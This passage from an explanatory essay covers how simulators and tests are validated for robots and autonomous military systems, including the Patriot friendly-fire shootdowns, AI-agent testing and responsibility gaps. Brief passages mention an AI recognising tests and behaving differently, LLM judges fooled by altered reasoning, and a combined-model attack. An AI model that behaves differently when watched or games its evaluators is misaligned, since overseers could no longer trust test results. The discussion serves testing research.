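S̄ and R̄ are the average simulated and real scores. The correlation r is 1 if the points lie exactly on any rising line, even one far from the line where simulated and real scores are equal. For the two delivery robots, r is 1, but this is meaningless because r is always 1 or −1 with only two robots, unless their simulated or real scores tie. The *Spearman correlation* applies the same formula to the ranks of the scores.

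Ranks alone don't show whether a mistake matters, because swapping two nearly equal systems counts as much as swapping a good one and a bad one that are next to each other in the ranking. Researchers therefore also use the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each system, they find the others that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, take the largest real difference in success rate between it and any of them, and average these differences over all systems. A score of zero means the simulator made no ranking errors.

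*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) shows how far the measures can diverge. The researchers compared five models in the RoboTwin simulator and on a real two-armed robot. HyVLA ranked first in RoboTwin as released but fourth on the robot, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was only 0.40. After the researchers repaired the simulator's faults, the correlation rose to 0.97. The mean maximum rank violation, calculated from their results, was only 0.08 even before the repair, because the models that the simulator ranked in the wrong order differed by at most four successes in 30 real trials. With so few trials, chance could explain part of the real ranking.

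A stricter test is whether the same cases fail. *SC3-Eval* (2026) points out that two test methods can agree on a success rate but disagree on which attempts fail and why. Engineers need those details to repair a fault. The percentage of matching outcomes can also be misleading. Suppose a robot fails in ten of 100 simulated encounters and in ten of the same 100 real ones, but never in the same encounter. The outcomes match in 80 per cent of cases, but they would match in about 82 per cent if the failures were distributed at random in both sets. For dangerous scenarios, a more useful measure is how many of the real failures the simulator also showed.

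### Driving scenes and robot arms

*The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues, 2024) studied software that finds vehicles in images. The researchers were interested in military uses, but they used traffic scenes because real and simulated versions of the same scenes were available. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding vehicles and labelling them correctly.

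The study used KITTI, a set of videos filmed from a car in Karlsruhe, and a copy of five of its scenes made with a game engine. For the smaller of two detectors, the easiest and hardest scenes were the same in both versions. It scored 0.82 on the real video of the easiest scene, a forest road, and 0.79 on the simulated copy. On the hardest, a road with a busy intersection, it scored 0.36 and 0.35. The other three scenes ranked in a different order in simulation, and the score for a crowded street dropped from 0.70 to 0.55.

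Part of that difference came from how the images were labelled. The people who labelled the real images missed some partly hidden cars, while the program that labelled the simulated images marked cars that a person could hardly see. The detector therefore lost points on the real images for finding unlabelled cars and on the simulated images for missing cars that were almost invisible. The simulated copy also left out some vehicles.

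The researchers then rebuilt an Eindhoven intersection in a game engine and matched its light and weather to four real videos. The smaller detector scored as follows:

| Conditions | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Day, rain | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Night, dry | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Night, rain | 0.53 | 0.38 |

In real images, darkness alone lowered the detector's score by 0.03, and rain at night lowered it by another 0.11. In simulation, darkness lowered it by 0.19 and rain did not lower it further, although Fokkinga and colleagues thought the simulated scenes looked realistic. An army that trusted the simulator would be too cautious on clear nights and not cautious enough in the rain. The larger detector scored 0.61 on real rainy nights and 0.59 on simulated ones, so a team that checked only this condition would have accepted the simulator, even though the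 simulated score for clear nights was off by 0.20. The real data were limited to 60 labelled images for each condition, all from one camera.

Hickok's experiment had the same five policies act in both simulation and the real world, so an early mistake could affect everything that followed. Hickok tested the policies, which were trained without any data from the real setup, on 45 arrangements of objects. The simulated results put all five in the correct order but overstated every success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points. The best policy succeeded in 84 per cent of simulated attempts and 64 per cent of real ones, and the worst in 24 and 16 per cent. Only one real trial separated the bottom two, which succeeded eight and seven times.

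The simulator ranked every system correctly, but it missed many individual failures. The real robot failed in 146 of the 225 pairs, and in 57 of those (39 per cent) the simulated robot had succeeded.

*YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) found a similar pattern with two policies. The policy that did better in simulation also did better in reality in eight of nine comparisons, but simulated success rates differed from real ones by 31 percentage points on average. In the ninth comparison, which involved a cup, the policies succeeded in 40 and 35 per cent of real attempts, a difference that could easily be chance, but in 37.5 and 73.75 per cent of simulated ones. A team with only the simulated figures would have been confident in a choice that was probably wrong.

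### Video models as simulators

Learned world models, which generate the images a robot would see after each action, might spare engineers from building every simulated object by hand. Google DeepMind adapted its Veo 2 video generator for this purpose. Given a first image and a series of robot poses, the adapted model generates what the robot's four cameras would show. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials.

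Eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot attempted five tasks, such as putting a snack bar in a lunch bag, in videos generated by the Veo model. People watched each eight-second video and judged whether the robot had succeeded. Veo ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. Hickok advises treating simulated success as an upper limit on real success. That fits the robot arm, but Veo erred in the other direction, so testers have to measure each simulator's bias.

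The team also used the model to look for unsafe behaviour. One AI system wrote requests and matching scenes, and another checked that each scene contained a hazard and that the robot could act safely only by using both the image and the request. In one scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly while a person's hand was near it, and the simulated gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

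This is good evidence that a video model can find real hazards without risking injury. However, it yields examples of failures, not a failure rate. The team doesn't report how many dangerous behaviours the model missed or how many of its warnings were false. The model also has trouble simulating contact between small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the robot was handling something else.

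Other world models have matched real rankings even more closely. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), predicted and real success rates for six policies had a correlation of 0.983 over 540 evaluations. But the researchers gave the model each policy's actions in advance, so the policies never responded to generated images. The eight policies in *RoboWorld* (2026) did respond to generated images, and their ranking still closely matched a real-world leaderboard.

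These models are much worse at showing how a policy fails than how often it succeeds. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of them with RoboTwin. The model that best tracked success rates had a correlation of 0.60 with RoboTwin, but only 0.05 for the stage at which each policy failed. A second run of RoboTwin had correlations of 0.94 and 0.90 with the first, so chance can't explain much of the difference.

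Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes that make a policy fail. One policy always picked up a bottle turned to −60 degrees and never picked it up at −80. Four of the seven models predicted that the policy would do better at −80 degrees, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such pairs of conditions, the models understated the change in 95 per cent of predictions. The researchers had chosen the pairs because success changed sharply between them, so the models may not understate smaller changes as often. The figures also compare the models with another simulator, not with a real robot. But a tester who wants to know how far a bottle can turn before the robot can't pick it up needs a model that predicts these sharp changes.

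One likely cause is that most training videos show robots succeeding. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a video model that showed a robot cleanly lifting a milk carton when it should have shown the lift failing. The video had no visible flaw to warn the viewer.

Failures were common in all these real-world comparisons. Even the best system on Hickok's table failed in 36 per cent of real attempts. If a truck fails in one encounter in 100,000, testers need millions of real encounters to check the simulator's estimate of that rate. The starting conditions were often familiar too. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations, but its starting arrangements came from the range used to train the simulator. These experiments therefore don't show whether a simulator that is accurate about cups on a table is also accurate about rare failures.

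### The circularity of validating combat simulations

For combat, real comparisons are often impossible as well as expensive. The argument runs as follows:

1. A simulated result supports a decision only if the simulator is accurate for that kind of case.
2. Engineers establish its accuracy by comparing simulated and real results in that kind of case.
3. Nobody can stage the combat cases of most interest, such as an attack on a convoy in a crowded village.
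4. Records of past attacks can't fill the gap, because the enemy changes its methods.
5. Engineers therefore can't establish that the simulator is accurate for these cases, and its results alone can't support the decision.

Teams simulate these scenarios because running them for real is too dangerous, so nobody can check the simulator against a real run. Defending the simulator on the grounds that its results look plausible is circular, because the team judges plausibility by the same beliefs that it built into the simulator. Agreement between two simulators doesn't help much if both use the same intelligence estimate of the enemy's jammer.

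*LAWS* (Bruzzone, Franzinetti et al., 2018), an early paper on lethal autonomous weapons, called simulation "the only empirical approach" that makers and users have for answering accusations of negligence. It described code review as impractical and unlikely to work. But a simulation calculates what follows from its designers' assumptions, and its results become evidence about the world only when someone compares them with observations. In 2024, Fokkinga and colleagues concluded that they still had no method for validating simulated test data without real data.

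One objection to the second premise is that engineers can validate a simulation part by part. They can compare simulated dust with lidar readings from a real dirt road, measure braking on a range, test the receiver against a real jammer in a shielded room, and time operators at a console. This is the best place to start, but accurate parts don't guarantee an accurate whole, because the parts affect one another. A truck that brakes in dust changes the dust cloud behind it, which may blind the next truck, whose operator then gets two warnings at once. Measurements of single trucks and single warnings don't cover this. Engineers can also stage a milder version of the whole case, with slow trucks, a dummy and a friendly jammer, and write down the simulator's prediction beforehand. If that prediction is wrong, they have no reason to trust the simulator's predictions about an attack.

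Sofia and colleagues propose adversarial testing in 2026 and 2027, then a demonstration of step-by-step certification, and finally validation under real operational conditions in 2029 and 2030. If armed forces follow that order, they will have a way to certify such systems before they have the most relevant evidence about whether the simulations are right.

Past combat data can still help, which weakens the fourth premise. Engineers could build a simulator from records up to March and test its predictions against what happened to convoys in April. This is a much harder test than adjusting the simulator until it reproduces battles whose outcomes are already known. If the simulator predicts well one month ahead but poorly six months ahead, the engineers also learn how quickly the enemy's changes make it out of date. But the records can be biased. The worst attacks may be missing because a truck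 that burned out may have left no log.

Engineers can also relax the first premise by trying to bound the simulator's error. They then need to show only that the error is too small to change the decision. If the simulator predicts one collision in 500,000 missions and the limit is one in 100,000, the truck still passes unless the real risk is more than five times the prediction. It is difficult to justify that factor of five. In Hickok's bin task, a policy with no failures in nine simulated trials failed in six of nine real ones, and multiplying the simulated failure rate by any factor would still have given zero. A bound is more convincing for an error with a physical limit, such as the power of a jammer that fits on a pickup truck, than for one that depends on what an enemy might think of next.

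The replies limit the circularity but don't remove it. It is a much greater problem for a claim that a weapon is safe than for a failure found in simulation. If a simulated drone attacks a vehicle with a red cross on its roof, testers can often put a real marked vehicle in front of an unarmed drone and see whether the software selects it as a target, much as Google DeepMind did with its props. If the simulated drone never makes that mistake, testers have no particular case to recreate in the real world.

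### Simulated civilians

A programme has to name someone responsible for how civilians look and behave in its simulator. The US Department of Defense has named agencies responsible for representing foreign forces and terrain, but villagers fit neither category. If nobody is named, the decision may fall to whoever builds the scenario, perhaps a contractor with a library of ready-made figures.

Bruzzone and colleagues say simulations should address risks that include civilian casualties and the question of which agents a weapon has to treat morally. A simulation can't settle that question, because its designers need the answer before they can count a run as a failure. They have to get it from the law and the people responsible for the weapon's use.

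A simulation can't record harm to a kind of person it leaves out. A weapon that fires at everyone with a rifle makes no mistakes in a simulator where only enemy soldiers carry rifles. If 100 of every 1,000 encounters instead involve farmers carrying rifles to guard livestock, or soldiers trying to surrender with rifles still in their hands, the same weapon fires wrongly in 10 per cent of encounters. A report of "no civilian casualties" from the first simulator would be true, but it would be no evidence that the weapon is safe for civilians.

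Leaving out children causes a different error, because a test in which every pedestrian is an adult whom the convoy truck detects in time can't reveal that the truck detects a small child too late to stop. The labels may also hide errors with ambulances. If software sorts vehicles only into cars, trucks and tanks, it can be scored as correct for calling an ambulance a truck, although the difference between them decides whether an attack is lawful.

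Realistic behaviour is harder to simulate than realistic appearance. Designers might make all civilians run away from gunfire, but real people also freeze, hide in bad places or run towards an injured relative. If only fighters ever approach the shooting in the simulator, a policy can learn to treat anyone who approaches as hostile, and it will score well for doing so when tested in the same simulator.

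No simulator will ever include everyone, and reliable recordings of civilians under fire are scarce, but testers can safely check some of the most important cases. Actors can surrender in front of a camera with no weapon attached, by raising their hands, holding a white cloth or lying on the ground as if wounded, and an ambulance can drive past in real dust. People who know the region can point out, for example, that farmers there carry rifles. Actors can't reproduce what people do when they are terrified, so these tests are much better for checking whether the software recognises a surrender than whether simulated civilians behave like real ones.

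A capable AI model might also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently there than in the field. Even a simulator that models physics, sensors and people accurately would then give a misleading result.

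## What a finite set of tests leaves out

Even with a perfectly accurate simulator, testers can miss a fault if they never run the case that would expose it. *Coverage* is the share of a stated set that their tests have exercised. The set may be lines of code, written requirements, scenarios or conditions in the operating envelope, and a test programme can cover all of one set but very little of another.

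### Four kinds of coverage

*Code coverage* is the share of a program's instructions that ran at least once during testing. Suppose the convoy truck's emergency braking program brakes if something is within 15 metres and otherwise drives on. Two tests, one with a pedestrian at 10 metres and one with an empty road, give 100 per cent code coverage, but neither shows whether the truck can stop within 15 metres on a wet road.

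Code coverage is almost no help in judging how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. Every image goes through the same multiplications and additions, so one photograph can run nearly all the code. Researchers have instead tried measuring which of the network's artificial neurons respond. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) calls such measures imperfect and hard to interpret.

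*Requirements coverage* is the share of written requirements that have at least one test. If the truck's contract lists 200 requirements, 200 tests can cover them all. "The truck shall stop for pedestrians" counts as covered after a single test in which one adult crosses the road at noon. Full coverage also doesn't require a test that combines dust and jamming unless a requirement mentions the combination.

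*Envelope coverage* is the share of the declared operating conditions in which testers have run the system. They might divide the truck's envelope into five speed bands, four ranges of visibility and three road surfaces, which makes 60 cells. One uneventful drive in each cell covers the whole envelope, but if nobody steps onto the road during those drives, the emergency brake never operates.

*Scenario coverage* is the share of listed scenarios that testers have run. A team that lists 50 scenarios and runs all of them reports 100 per cent, even if all 50 take place on dry gravel in clear air at 30 km/h and so cover only one of the 60 cells in the envelope. A team can also raise its percentage by removing scenarios it hasn't run from the list.

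### Ten factors and an eleventh

Suppose testers describe each encounter by ten factors: the truck's speed, its load, the slope, the road surface, the dust, the light, the strength of the jamming, the delay in the brakes, and the pedestrian's distance and speed. If each factor can take five values, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. If each encounter lasts 20 seconds, a hundred computers running in real time could simulate them all in about 23 days. Running them all on a test range, day and night at ten minutes each, would take 186 years.

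Testers can run fewer tests if most failures need only two conditions to coincide. Ten factors with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. Each test covers 45 of these combinations, so testers need at least 25 tests, and a few dozen well-chosen ones can cover them all.

Combinations of three factors are much harder to cover. There are 120 sets of three factors, each with 125 combinations, and 40 tests can include at most 4,800 of the 15,000 total. For any set of four factors, 40 tests can include at most 40 of the 625 combinations. Richard and colleagues warn that nobody has validated for AI agents the assumption that failures come from a few interacting factors. These agents are language-model systems that work through many steps with tools and memory.

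Testing all 9,765,625 combinations still leaves out any factor that nobody listed. If every simulated lens is clean, no test shows what the truck does with mud on the lens, and nothing in the results would reveal the omission. Adding mud as an eleventh factor with five values gives 48,828,125 combinations, of which the testers have run a fifth, all with a clean lens. Testing only five values of each factor can also miss faults that occur between them, such as one that appears only at 37 km/h when the tests use 30 and 40.

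### Estimating what nobody has seen

The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good, uses the failures that testers have found to estimate how likely they are to meet a new kind:

P(the next run shows a new type of failure) ≈ f₁/n

Here n is the number of runs and f₁ is the number of failure types that appeared exactly once. Suppose 10,000 random runs of the truck produce 60 failures of nine types. Four types account for 55 of the failures, and the other five appear once each. The estimate f₁/n is 5/10,000, or one in 2,000. A fleet that has 50 such encounters a day would have its first new type of failure after about 40 days, on average.

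The formula works because the testers nearly missed any type that appears only once. If a type has probability p in each run, the chance that it appears exactly once in n runs is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that the first n − 1 runs miss it and the last run finds it is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is smaller by a factor of n. Summing over all types shows that f₁/n equals, on average, the chance that the last run finds a new type.

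The estimate depends on how testers classify failures. If they treat all 60 failures as different types, it rises to 60/10,000. The estimate is also unreliable when f₁, the number of types seen exactly once, is small. If ten rare failure types each have a probability of one in 100,000 per run, there is a 37 per cent chance that 10,000 runs will show none of them. If that happens and every other type has appeared at least twice, the estimate is zero, even though, on average, one encounter in 10,000 will produce one of the ten.

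More importantly, the estimate assumes that future cases resemble the sampled ones. The runs must be drawn at random from the conditions in which the truck will work, so runs from a search that steers towards failures don't qualify. The estimate can account for unseen failures only if the simulator can produce them, which excludes failures caused by mud if the simulator contains none, or by a jammer that the enemy builds next year.

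### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks missiles and aircraft by radar and fires missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The official inquiries found some causes that training had not covered and others that earlier tests had already revealed.

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, the computer of a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. Such missiles home in on radar signals. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply and fired. Their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

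The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, lists eight contributing factors. One was the criteria Patriot's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles. They covered missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

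Several other things had to go wrong. The Tornado's transponder, the device that replies to such queries, had passed a check before the engines started. It most likely lost power later, and the cockpit might not have shown this kind of failure. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query that all coalition aircraft could answer. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew knew little about other traffic in the area. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

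The crew were fully trained, but the training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than on the threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation blamed a transponder failure and found that the crew had followed procedure. The British account is more useful to a tester because it shows how many conditions a test would have had to combine.

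On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier, killing Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), drawing on a summary by US Central Command, reports that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also mistook the jet for a missile. Each site's report made operators at the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. A second battery is a good safeguard against a fault in the first, but a much weaker one if both run the same software and their crews have had the same training.

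The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. But the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, whereas in Iraq those nine missiles came amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

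Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. At that rate, a trial with 100 friendly flights would have had only about a 0.5 per cent chance of producing one. Many of the flights probably never came near a Patriot, so the risk to those that did was higher. But American Patriot units made 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft.

Testers had already seen some of Patriot's underlying faults. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley, a US Army researcher, describes operational tests in which the software misclassified what it was tracking. Developers didn't fully correct the problem in later versions, and crews didn't learn about it in training. The Defense Science Board adds that the electronic identification system had performed poorly in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix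 it. More tests would not have helped with these faults unless someone had acted on the results.

The board recommended repairing the identification system, sharing more information between air-defence units and giving operators more control. According to Hawley, it also wanted training to include confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's transponder fails. The commander who reviewed the inquiry added a check of every aircraft's transponder after take-off and a cockpit warning for every way it can fail.

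This kind of mistake still happens. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both aviators ejected safely. The ship had mistaken friendly jets for missiles, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

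### From "it passed" to "it is fit to field"

A commander who hears that a system has passed its tests may conclude that it is fit to field. That takes more premises than the test report supplies:

1. The system passed its tests.
2. The system that enters service is the one that passed.
3. Conditions in service resemble those in the tests.
4. The tests would probably have exposed any failure frequent or serious enough to matter.
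5. A pass means that the system does what its users need.
6. The remaining risk is worth taking.

Only the first premise is a test result, and for Patriot even that was doubtful. The second is doubtful for a battery that goes to war without its communications equipment. The third fails if designers prepare for heavy missile attacks but the sky is full of friendly aircraft. The fourth fails for a shootdown that happens once in 20,000 flights, unless the test programme is enormous. The fifth failed for the crews, because Hawley found that the Army had evaluated them on routine drills although the war required judgement.

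Engineers have always reasoned from a few tests to many uses, which works because they understand the physics between the tested points. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes, for example, will also hold any lighter load of the same kind. Engineers have no such knowledge of a neural network, which may detect a pedestrian at 20 and 30 metres but miss the same person at 25.

The sixth premise concerns *residual risk*, the risk that remains after testing and safeguards and that someone accepts by deploying the system. No test can settle whether that risk is worth taking. A commander facing ballistic missiles might reasonably have fielded Patriot even knowing that it would sometimes misclassify friendly aircraft. Knowing this, the commander could also have kept friendly aircraft on safe return routes, as the Defense Science Board later proposed.

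### Eight assumptions that AI agents weaken

The second to fourth premises are harder to defend for AI agents. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence continuously and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing". To examine what such a promise can mean, Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices.

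| What established tests assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide possible behaviour into groups and test a sample of each | It devises new plans as it works |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to consult |
| The connected tools and systems are known before deployment | It can gain tools and helper agents after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Small early differences affect every later step, and memory can carry over between trials |
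| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents pass one another free text, and errors travel with it |
| A human can understand the system and step in in time | It can act faster than staff can check |

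In one of their examples, which concerns the first assumption, an agent proposes two reassignments of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who groups both under "unit reassignments" and tests only the first learns nothing about the second.

For the seventh, Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two AI models that each gave unsafe answers less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. Together they produced unsafe results 43 per cent of the time. The experiment didn't involve a military system, but it is good evidence that combining safe components can produce an unsafe system.

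The case for all eight is mostly reasoning from how agents work. Richard and colleagues ran no tests of their own and could read only public documents, so some armed forces may already have better methods than the study shows. Their conclusion is also limited: the documented methods don't support a broad claim that an agent is safe for military command. With methods that are still maturing, testers might be able to support narrower claims:

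- The agent is reliable in one defined role, such as advising on supplies in a stated type of operation.
- Testers can recognise an unsafe series of steps even when the final answer looks acceptable.
- Software checks the most consequential actions against explicit rules before the agent carries them out.
- The agent's results vary by no more than a stated amount when it repeats a task from the same starting memory.

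Because people can't read every step of every run, researchers use other language models as judges. In one benchmark, no judge did well on every type of task. Another study found that changing only an agent's written reasoning, and not its actions, could raise the judges' false positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues therefore consider such judges more suitable for exploring behaviour than for certifying it.

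### Building an assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, based on test evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Richard and colleagues divide it into claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. They see the argument as the weak point for agents, because a team can state a clear claim and collect accurate evidence without showing that the evidence applies once the agent is in use.

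Here is a short case for the convoy truck, with invented figures:

- **Claim:** On dry, graded roads at up to 10 metres per second, the truck stops before hitting an adult standing in its path.
- **Evidence:** In 60 braking tests with a full load, the truck never needed more than 16 metres to react and stop. In 300 runs through dust on a range, it always detected a dummy at 20 metres or more.
- **Argument:** The truck has at least 4 metres to spare. The dummy reflects laser light as a person does, the dust on the range was at least as thick as on the convoy's route, and the trucks in service have the same brakes, sensors and software.

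A reviewer can now challenge each part of the argument. If the dust on the route is thicker than in the tests, the results of the 300 runs are still accurate but no longer support the claim. The army can then measure the dust, test in thicker dust or lower the speed limit. The people who write the case usually want approval, so it helps to have someone else look for flaws in it.

The case also estimates part of the residual risk. For 300 runs with no failures, the formula for failure-free trials gives 95 per cent confidence that the truck detects the dummy too late in at most 1 per cent of runs. If convoys meet someone standing on a dusty road once in 500 missions, the risk of a collision from late detection is at most about one in 50,000 missions. An army whose limit is one in 100,000 needs 600 runs with no failures. The army must also address children and wet roads, which the claim doesn't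 cover.

### Limits, stages and expiry dates

The simplest way to make gaps in testing less dangerous is to restrict the conditions in which a system may operate. If the army bans the truck from wet roads, it no longer needs evidence about them, provided that the truck or its crew can tell when a road is wet. Richard and colleagues point out that combat is harder to restrict this way than driving, because an enemy can force a system outside its permitted conditions, for example with smoke. Restrictions can also create new dangers. Tighter criteria would probably have spared the Tornado, but they might have let through a type of missile that nobody knew Iraq had.

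*Limits enforced while the system runs* can stop some untested behaviour. A filter might keep the truck below 10 metres per second in dust, even if its policy commands a higher speed. For agents, a filter that examines one action at a time can miss a violation made up of several permitted steps. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that obtains protective medical markings for an aircraft, adds ammunition to its load and then sends it across the front line. The software described in the paper checks each proposed action against what has already happened and blocks actions that would break a rule before they take effect.

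Such limits depend on the information they receive. Patriot's query to the Tornado's transponder was one such limit. A reply would have prevented the launch, but the transponder was silent. Safeguards also add parts that can interact in unexpected ways. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. It points to disasters that occurred despite careful design and several backups. This is a good reason to test safeguards together with the system, though not to leave them out.

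In *staged fielding*, an army starts with a few machines under close supervision and adds more as they prove reliable. In 2019, Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs proposed a similar progression for test flights in *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*. After simulated runs, a real autonomous aircraft flies with simulated crewed ones. Real crewed aircraft then join, at first in separate airspace, and the separation shrinks as confidence grows.

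Like other live trials, the early stages mainly expose common faults. Ten trucks that each make five missions a day complete 3,000 missions in 60 days. If no mission has a dangerous failure, the army can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of such failures is below one in 1,000 missions, which is still a hundred times higher than a limit of one in 100,000.

*Monitoring* means continuing to look for failures once the system is in service. Collisions should be too rare to learn much from, so engineers watch for earlier signs of trouble, such as average detection distance falling from 30 metres to 24. For an agent, Richard and colleagues describe keeping an unchanged copy of the approved version, giving it a sample of the inputs the agent in service receives, and comparing how the two behave. They also warn that a monitor can miss a slow decline if its baseline for normal behaviour is continually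 updated.

Finally, test results can go out of date. Figueiredo and colleagues note that testing a system that learns shows only how it behaves at the time of the test. An army could cancel an approval after six months, or as soon as the software, the sensors, the agent's memory or the enemy's methods change by more than a stated amount. Richard and colleagues recommend defining such conditions in advance and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They add that nobody yet knows how large a change in an agent's behaviour should trigger new tests.

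The ground check of the Tornado's transponder was out of date within one mission, and repeating it after take-off would have taken little effort. Letting a whole weapon's approval expire during a war is much harder, because the units that depend on it may have no replacement. An expiry date therefore needs a plan for what those units will do without the weapon. Otherwise, they will probably keep using it after the evidence is out of date.

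## Who answers when an untested case causes harm

Suppose an army sends the convoy truck out after its approval has expired, in thicker dust than it was tested in, and the truck kills a villager. When her family ask who is responsible, they could mean four different things.

People asking who is responsible for the harm may want to know who deserves *moral blame*, meaning who did wrong without a good excuse. They may be asking about *legal liability*, meaning whether a court can punish someone or order them to pay. They may want an explanation, which the decision-makers can owe even if every decision was reasonable. Or they may need compensation, which can come from someone who did nothing wrong, as when an insurer pays for storm damage to a roof.

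When an untested case causes harm, it can leave two kinds of gap. In a *responsibility gap*, no one seems morally to blame, because no one could foresee or control what the machine did. In an *accountability gap*, no one can in practice make any person or body explain, pay or accept punishment. If the truck failed in a way that nobody could have expected, but the army explains what happened and supports the family, only the responsibility gap exists. If an official knowingly approved a truck that couldn't detect people in dust, and secrecy rules keep the file closed, there is an accountability gap even though someone is to blame.

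*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates blame from the duty to explain, and the explanations people owe one another from those that public bodies owe citizens. It also describes a gap in "active responsibility", which occurs when the people who build or use a system don't see preventing harm as their job, or can't do it. For example, soldiers may know that they must use a new weapon lawfully and still misuse it because of poor training or pressure from superiors.

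### The argument that no one is to blame

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people ordinarily assign blame for machines. Users learn from the operating manual what a machine will do, which gives them control over it. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects a candle to explode.

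Learning machines don't fit this pattern. In one of Matthias's examples, a Mars rover photographs the ground it crosses, stores an estimate of how easy the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. Then it falls into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't command it to go there. The programmer chose a suitable learning method and implemented it correctly, but the rover's choice depended on records it collected after landing.

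Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft hasn't mistaken them for fighters. It has reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Together, the two papers support this argument:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen and controlled it.
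2. The designers of a learning machine can't foresee or control what it does after it has learned.
3. The commander who sends it out and the operator who supervises it can't do so either.
4. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate.
6. Therefore no one is to blame.

Matthias supports the claim about designers by pointing out that a neural network contains no list of rules that a programmer could read and correct. If it keeps learning in use, it has to try things that may turn out badly, so its designers must allow for errors in advance. Operators can't always make up for this, because some machines have more information than their supervisors or act too fast for them. Sparrow adds that a pilot who approves every strike may still depend on software to identify hostile aircraft.

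Sparrow considers several ways of punishing a machine, including docking its wages, restraining it and destroying it. He argues that none would count as punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy, and they would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too young to bear the blame.

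Matthias thinks society won't give up learning machines and must adapt its morals and laws to the responsibility gap. Sparrow, by contrast, concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. In his view, a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, and an army that ignores this treats its enemies like vermin. But he limits the argument to machines that really choose their own targets. He compares the autonomous weapons of 2007 to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place.

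### Who knew that the case was untested
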